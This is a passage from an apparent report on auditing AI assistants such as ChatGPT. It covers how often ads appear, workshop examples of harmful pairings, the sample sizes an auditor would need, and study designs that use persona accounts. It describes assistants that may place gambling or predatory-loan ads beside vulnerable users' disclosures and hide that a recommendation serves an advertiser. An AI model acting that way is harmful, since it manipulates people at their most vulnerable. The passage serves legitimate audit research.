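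Other tests measured how often ads appear and whether they are relevant. *ChatGPT shows adverts for a quarter of commercial search queries* (Kitson, 2026) reports that the marketing company SE Ranking sent 50,000 prompts in 20 categories and found ads on 25–30% of commercial queries, about the same as in Google's AI Mode. The Star-Telegram reports that a company called Floodlight searched ChatGPT for baby gear and got ads for Choice Hotels, Nissan and Car and Driver. Matching this loose could easily produce some harmful pairings by chance.

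In *Queering the Audits* (2026), four workshop participants discussed harmful pairings, such as casino promotions for someone who has disclosed a gambling problem, or predatory loans for someone who has talked about debt. They also pointed out that users can't tell when a recommendation serves an advertiser. The participants were discussing a scenario and didn't measure anything, but their examples are a good list of things for auditors to look for.

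In October, OpenAI said in *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) that it was developing new ways to understand "brand suitability". In advertising, the term usually means keeping a brand away from content that could embarrass it. A measure of brand suitability in this sense could rate a casino ad beside a chat about holiday plans as suitable, even if the user had disclosed a gambling problem the week before.

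An outside test of that pairing would need many conversations. Suppose gambling ads make up 2% of the ads that ordinary accounts receive, and the auditor wants an 80% chance of detecting a doubling to 4% in accounts that have disclosed a gambling problem. If every ad were independent, each group would need about 1,140 ads. Lurie and colleagues' accounts received about one ad for every 35 conversations, so each group would need about 40,000 conversations. At SE Ranking's rate for commercial queries, each would need only about 4,100. The auditor should therefore have the accounts ask about things people buy, such as hotels or phones, and count the gambling ads that appear.

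### Which lessons carry over from feeds

The statistical lessons from auditing feeds all apply to assistants, and a persona test of an assistant is no better a measure of prevalence than a persona test of TikTok.

Repetition is less suspicious in audits of assistants than it was in the Media Matters test of X. An auditor can ask an assistant the same question 20 times to estimate the rate of bad answers, provided the auditor reports all 20 answers.

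Assistants are also easier to seed. An account may have to watch 100 videos before TikTok responds to an interest, whereas a tester can give an assistant the fact under test in one sentence. That sentence can be unrealistic in ways that are hard to notice, because real users may never volunteer the fact or may reveal it gradually over months.

Tests of assistants usually affect other people less, since a private conversation doesn't add likes to anybody's post. A company could still use the conversation to train later models. CCDH turned off the setting that allows this before starting any conversations.

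In a feed audit, labellers shouldn't know who received an item. But the safety of an assistant's reply depends on the user, so raters should be told the relevant facts about her, though not whether the assistant's memory was on.

### What would settle it

A convincing study would run the four-cell experiment both on the product and through the API, with the stored disclosure pasted into each API request. If the results matched, auditors could do most later tests through the API, which is much cheaper. If the product did worse, the likely cause would be either its memory or its added instructions, and results from the accounts that disclosed the fact in the same conversation would help show which.

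To make the personas realistic without exposing anyone to harmful replies, the researchers could work with clinicians to recruit people who have recovered from eating disorders. These volunteers would write the disclosures and questions as they would have worded them when they were ill. Persona accounts would send the messages, and the volunteers would never see the replies.

Only the companies can find out how often harmful combinations occur. OpenAI could count the users whose saved memories mention an eating disorder and how many of them received dieting advice or a weight-loss ad in a given month. It could publish those totals without revealing anyone's conversations, and an independent auditor could check the count on a sample after the company removed names and other identifying details.
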